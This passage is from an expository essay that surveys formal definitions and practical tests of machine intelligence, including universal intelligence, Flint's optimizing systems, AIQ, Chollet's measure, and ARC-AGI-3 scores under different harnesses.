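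*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on reflective oracles and bases its agent on self-prediction. The agent's hypotheses are about universes that contain it, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth, the predictions converge to the right probabilities. The paper constructs agents that meet this condition with a prior over all computable universes, including those that contain other agents of the same kind.

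Self-prediction matters most when two agents resemble each other. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the twin does, so causal decision theory recommends it. An agent that expects the twin to make the same choice with probability s compares an expected score of 3s for cooperating with 5(1 − s) + s for defecting. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

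The prior itself leads agents to expect such similarities. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two different agents of this size take about 2,000 bits, whereas two copies of the same agent take only slightly more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives a universe with two copies almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of one with two different agents.

Universal intelligence can't include this game because its environments are fixed rules that don't depend on the agent under test. Some environments contain a copy of one particular agent, but none contains a copy of whichever agent is being scored. Against a fixed opponent in a single round, the defector always earns more. A measure that puts the agent's program into the world can pair the agent with a copy of itself, and then two cooperators earn three times as much as two defectors.

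The paper proves that its agents' behaviour converges to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about its similarity to others. This guarantee is limited because an agent can hold a false belief about an action it never tries. Like joint AIXI, these agents learn from rewards, so predicting themselves does not help solve the ontology problem.

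### Systems that return to their target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint starts from physical states and does not assume an agent. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a large set of starting configurations (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly subtracts a thousandth of the slope of (x² − 2)² at x. If the first guess is 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses slowly approach 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916 and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash after such interference.

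Not every first guess works, though Flint writes that any number will do. From −1 the program settles at −1.414, and from 30 it jumps to about −78 and then moves further and further away.

A building site is an optimising system too. In Flint's example, if someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it, and the site still ends up with the house in the blueprint. A billiard table is not an optimising system, because moving a single ball changes where all the others come to rest. A ball in a valley is one, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can then also cope with a barrier across the slope.

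Flint compares such systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Duality is the extent to which the part that optimises can be separated from the part it works on. This separation is easy for a robot that moves a vase and impossible for a tree that grows upwards. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Altering a few memory registers would make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no comparable change would make a ball roll to a different place.

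Yudkowsky's optimisation power depends on how improbable the final state was, whereas Flint's definition depends on whether the system recovers. Flint's definition classifies whole systems, so it doesn't yet score an agent. One commenter suggested adding the agent to many environments and counting the tasks for which it turns the environment into an optimising system, with more credit for quick and robust results. This turns the definition into a measure of generality, but someone has to choose the tasks.

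A target set is a simple kind of utility function, equal to 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Flint's observer infers it from the system's behavior alone. But a system usually converges on many outcomes at once. The building site ends up with a house, a heap of rubble and an empty larder, and it would still reach all three after a disturbance. The dynamics alone don't justify choosing the house as the target over the other two.

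The choice of variables also matters, because the target set has to be small and its relative size depends on which variables are used. Suppose ten molecules move at random between the two halves of a box. From any start, the left half soon contains four, five or six of them most of the time. If the observer records only the number on the left, these outcomes make up a target set of 3 out of 11 possible states. If the observer records which half each molecule is in, the same target set covers 672 of 1,024 arrangements. The gas therefore looks like a weak optimiser only under the first description.

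A reviewer of the essay also objected that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards a result without knowing in advance which one it is in. Flint's definition doesn't use this ability to distinguish agents from spreading bacteria or runaway global warming, which also move towards predictable states.

### How much has to change

Retargetability is central to another informal proposal published online. Its definition of intelligence is meant to avoid undefined terms, give a continuous score, apply to any kind of system, leave few grey areas and be usable in practice. In this proposal, an agent is anything that one chooses to describe as turning states of its environment into effects on that environment, which may include the agent's own internal state. The assessor chooses the goal. A weather vane points into the wind almost perfectly, so its "specific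 intelligence" for that goal is close to 1.

General intelligence depends on how much one has to modify the agent before it does well at other goals. Let S(g, m) be the best result for goal g after a modification of size m or less. The score is then

Σ v(g) × ∫ w(m) × S(g, m) dm,

where v(g) is the importance of the goal and w(m) gives less weight to larger modifications. If w(m) is e⁻ᵐ, and an agent gets 0 for a goal until a modification of size 1 raises its result to 0.9, the goal contributes 0.9/e, or about 0.33, before weighting. If the modification has to be of size 5, the contribution is about 0.006. A weather vane would need rebuilding for nearly every goal except its own, while a capable robot would need only an instruction.

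This measure handles the paperclip machine better than the earlier measures with assigned goals. If the machine's program stores its goal in one place, a small edit makes it produce staples, and the measure counts all the planning ability it then applies to making them. However, the measure still depends on goals, and the weights v(g) raise the same difficulty as Goertzel's distribution over goals.

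The size of a modification is an even bigger problem. A commenter on the proposal feared that many systems would become indistinguishable after large modifications, and the author admitted that it is unclear how to measure size in general. Two machines with the same behaviour may also need very different edits if one stores its goal in a single register and the other spreads it across millions of connections. The score would then depend on how the machines are built, but the definition is meant to work for any kind of system.

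For practical use, the author suggests allowing only text files as modifications. Before each task, a tester writes whatever seems helpful into a file for the agent, and the size of the file counts as the size of the modification. People can take the same test, provided the tasks don't conflict with their own goals. But with only text files allowed, the paperclip machine would again score badly.

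## What the measures show when they are run as tests

No program can compute universal intelligence, but running an agent in a sample of environments can give an estimate. Researchers who built such tests kept the simplifying assumption that the agent is separate from its environment, but they still had to choose a reference machine, a time limit and a scale for the rewards.

### Random programs as environments

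The most direct attempt came from Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They call their estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Instead of calculating the weights 2⁻ᴷ, they write programs at random. If a coin toss decides every bit, any given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Short programs therefore turn up more often by the right factor, and the estimate is a plain average over N programs p₁ to p_N:

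AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ (total reward of π in the environment that pᵢ computes).

This changes the weights a little, because every program that computes an environment now adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest one. It also saves a lot of computation. Finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test's letter series required running more than two trillion programs.

Legg and Veness built their reference machine by extending BF, a programming language with eight symbols. The symbols move a pointer along a tape of cells, change the number in a cell, read input, write output and form loops. In each cycle, the agent's actions go onto the input tape and the program runs. The program's first output is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and its second is the observation. For example, the program ",.." would read an action and write it twice, so the agent would only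 have to discover which action has the highest number.

Several practical choices separate AIQ from the original definition:

- A program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle drops out of the test. About 90 percent of programs stay within the limit.
- Programs that never read the agent's actions or never write any output drop out too.
- An extra instruction writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.
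- The first bit of each program decides whether to reverse all rewards, as on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine, so a random agent has an expected score of 0.

Legg and Veness also dropped the cap on total reward because they could not tell whether a random program would stay within it. Geometric discounting would have given less weight to the late cycles, when agents have learned the most, so they used a fixed number of equally weighted cycles.

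### Six programs in the expected order

With five symbols on the tape and 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks every action at random |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much long-run reward follows each action after each observation |
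| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ) and adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation, ran in 10,000 sampled programs per test. In shorter runs every learner scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complicated model takes longer to learn. So the choice of horizon can reverse a ranking in practice, as it did for the quick starter and the explorer.

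Legg and Veness then tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols, enlarged the observations, swapped the order of reward and observation on the tape, and raised the computing limit. None of this changed the overall pattern. Giving MC-AIXI more simulated futures consistently raised its score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

These results are somewhat reassuring about the reference machine. Hibbard had proved that with a badly chosen machine, a single environment can determine the score. This didn't happen with the first language Legg and Veness tried, which was small and ordinary. But all their variations were minor changes to that same machine, which they describe as a single data point. They also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents in the order they expected. That is a sensible first check, but it doesn't show whether to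 trust the measure on two agents whose order is in doubt.

The sample of programs also raises doubts about the scores. Almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five produced dull environments. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, many environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. An agent's score therefore combines results on trivial tasks and on tasks that few people would recognise as problems.

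### People against a simple learning program

The anYnt project, led by researchers in Spain and Australia, gave humans and a program the same test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe the prototype, called Λone, as a set of connected cells. The player moves from cell to cell, as do two figures called Good and Evil. Landing on Good's cell earns a positive reward, and landing on Evil's earns a negative one. Good and Evil follow the same movement rule, so a player who moves at random has an expected average reward of zero.

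The designers tried to avoid favouring any kind of subject. They did not arrange the cells in a grid, because people and many animals have an inborn ability to navigate in two dimensions. They also chose neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones, for example, would have helped people identify Evil. The test has seven environments, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each. The 350 moves in total take about 23 minutes at the designers' estimate of four seconds per move.

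The program was Q-learning, the method used by the Q agents in the AIQ test. Its results varied with the calculated difficulty of the environments as the theory predicted, and it did better than a random agent, but people did no better than Q-learning.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues offer several explanations. The environments were so small that a table could cover much of what might happen. With three cells, for instance, the player, Good and Evil can stand in only 18 arrangements. The exercises were independent, so people couldn't apply what they learned in one to the next. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the environments contained no noise. Legg and Veness suspect that the patterns were structured too randomly, which suits an algorithm better than a person. They also object that small random networks of cells are far from the full range of computable environments.

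One could instead accept the tie between people and Q-learning. Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people on their scale, and a formal measure is supposed to correct our intuitions as well as confirm them. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test had missed some components of intelligence. I think most readers would agree, but that conclusion rests on a prior belief, not derived from any formula, that people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

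### Games as a source of environments

If random environments are either trivial or baffling, an assessor could use environments that people have designed for people. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes sampling games written in a game description language, with short and quickly computed games more likely to be chosen. The video game industry already produces many well-tuned problems, and games come with scores.

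Schaul and colleagues deliberately keep the reward. They accept that intelligence might be partly contemplative and may not require goals, but they can't conceive of a way to measure an agent whose behaviour has no goal.

Their most useful addition is a separate learning phase. The agent practises for as long as it likes within a total time budget, then switches irreversibly to an evaluation phase, where it is scored on its average reward per game. The explorer from the earlier example would lose nothing by exploring during practice. Measuring improvement between early and late attempts would also reward learning, but an agent could cheat by playing badly at first. It has no incentive to do so when practice isn't scored. The proposal was a sketch, and Schaul and colleagues reported no scores.

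### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet made learning itself the quantity to measure. In his framework, a system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which then faces new situations from the same task. Intelligence belongs to the system that produces such programs, and skill belongs to the programs. His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is

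I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)].

The sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to a required level of skill, θ, and Pr(C) is the probability of that course. The weight ω expresses how much the assessor values the task. The other three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task:

- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the part that remains to be supplied even given the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.
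- P, the priors, is the part that the system already has before training.
- E, the experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Suppose the shortest solution has 100 bits, two systems each start with 20 of them, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. If the first system needs 40 bits of experience to reach the required skill, its fraction is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. If the second needs 80 bits, its fraction is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. The first system therefore counts as more intelligent, even though both reach the same skill.

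The look-up table of AIXI's answers scores close to the maximum on universal intelligence but close to zero on this measure, however well it performs, because a system that contains the solution from the start faces almost no generalisation difficulty. Dividing by priors and experience resembles Goertzel's division by computing resources, but here a weak system can't score highly by using very little, because training counts only if it leads to the required skill.

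Chollet's framework still relies on goals, because every task includes a scoring function that assigns a number to each response. The assessor also chooses θ, ω and the range of tasks. Chollet acknowledges this and argues that general intelligence makes sense only relative to some range of tasks, and that ours should be the range that matters to humans. Humans are themselves specialised. For example, they are good at finding their way in two dimensions, much worse in three and hopeless in four. His formula doesn't model why a system would try to score well, so a paperclip machine that refused to train would get no credit. Like universal intelligence, the formula is also uncomputable.

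### A game without instructions

Chollet released his measure with a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper on it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on what the player learned earlier.

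The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check resembles ideas from algorithmic information theory.

An agent's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needs and a is the number the agent needs, with h/a limited to 1.15. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1 percent. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches the human on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. If it takes twice as many actions as the human on those three levels, it scores 10 percent.

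ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels.

ARC-AGI-3 includes "goal-setting" among the abilities it measures, but its designers choose the goal. The prompt for AI models states that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, and the models have to discover what winning consists of. An agent in Legg and Hutter's setting is in much the same position, since it learns what earns reward only by acting. The discovery is harder in ARC-AGI-3 because the player gets confirmation only when it finishes a level.

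### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9 percent with another.

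The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

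| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. OpenAI had already found a smaller effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that scored 7.8 percent in the official harness. According to The Decoder, that harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold improvement to keeping the reasoning and condensing the context. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent mixes two tests. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent,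 which is still a very large gain in a few months.

The formal definitions help explain the discrepancy. A policy that discards its reasoning between turns differs from one that keeps it, so the two scores belong to two agents that share a network. A harness can also alter the environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which builds its own tests from the ARC-AGI-3 games, treats a change in the game's description or in the agent's observations as a new environment, even if the underlying task is the same. No one can say which score is the model's real one without first specifying the agent, and ARC Prize now reports both.

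Some harnesses give a model more than memory. Researchers wrote harnesses with three of the public games in mind, and one of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Much of the improvement evidently came from human knowledge built into the harness.

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

Astra finished the games, and at maximum effort with the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize had treated action efficiency as learning efficiency and hoped the new test would allow the first formal comparison of humans and AI on both. It had wrongly expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

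Yet counting actions captures only a system's experience within the game, not the priors it brings from training, which are also part of Chollet's denominator. A system that has practised on thousands of similar games could score as well as one that has never seen anything like them, although Chollet's formula would rate the second much higher. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model used the benchmark's usual colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. This suggests that the model had encountered the benchmark in training. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but it doesn't measure how well training has prepared the model for similar games.

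Like universal intelligence, the score also ignores how much thinking an agent does between actions. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The comparison is rough because those payments were mostly for people's time, but a measure that penalized resource use could easily reverse the ranking.

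The minimum universal intelligence that this result guarantees is almost worthless as an estimate. Even if a program of just 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, could simulate each game, which is surely too short, the 55 games together would have a weight below 2⁻⁹⁹⁴, so perfect play in all of them would add almost nothing to the sum. The score is good indirect evidence, because an agent that can work out such games can probably handle the simple environments that dominate Υ. But that is an inference about the agent, and the same inference would have failed for Deep Blue.

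ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize's games are deterministic, with fixed rules and definite endings, and the organization says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence in AI models. They find that models with better scores on the first two ARC tests don't reliably rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. This is a fair warning to anyone choosing a model for a job, but it's weaker as an argument about intelligence, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

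Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests. "Generality" is the aim of doing well across many tasks. "Stability" is the belief that some fixed set of tasks will stay representative, and "realism" is the belief that one underlying property explains success. They keep only the first. An engineer who builds a robot for handball and badminton, they argue, may find that it fails at polo, while one who aims at the whole range of sports needs no theory of "athletic intelligence". They define a model's generality as

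E_G(M) = the expected value of f_M(t) for a task t drawn from Q,

where f_M(t) is the model's performance on the task, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks.

This looks very much like universal intelligence under another name, with Q in place of the weights 2⁻ᴷ. Legg and Hutter's measure never depended on hidden mental properties, though dropping the word "intelligence" does avoid a dispute about them. Someone still has to choose Q and decide what counts as good performance on each task.

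Dhar and colleagues add that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and, following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others, calculate the spread S of the curve. They call 1/S a direct measure of generality, because a small spread means that a model succeeds on easy tasks and then declines cleanly as difficulty rises.

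By itself, however, 1/S favours weak models. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The formula gives S² = 1/12 for the first and 1,000/12 for the second, so the first counts as about 32 times as general, although the second solves all the same tasks and many harder ones. Reporting the average as well would expose the problem. An assessor who wanted a single ranking would then have to decide how to weigh breadth against consistency, which depends on what the model is for.
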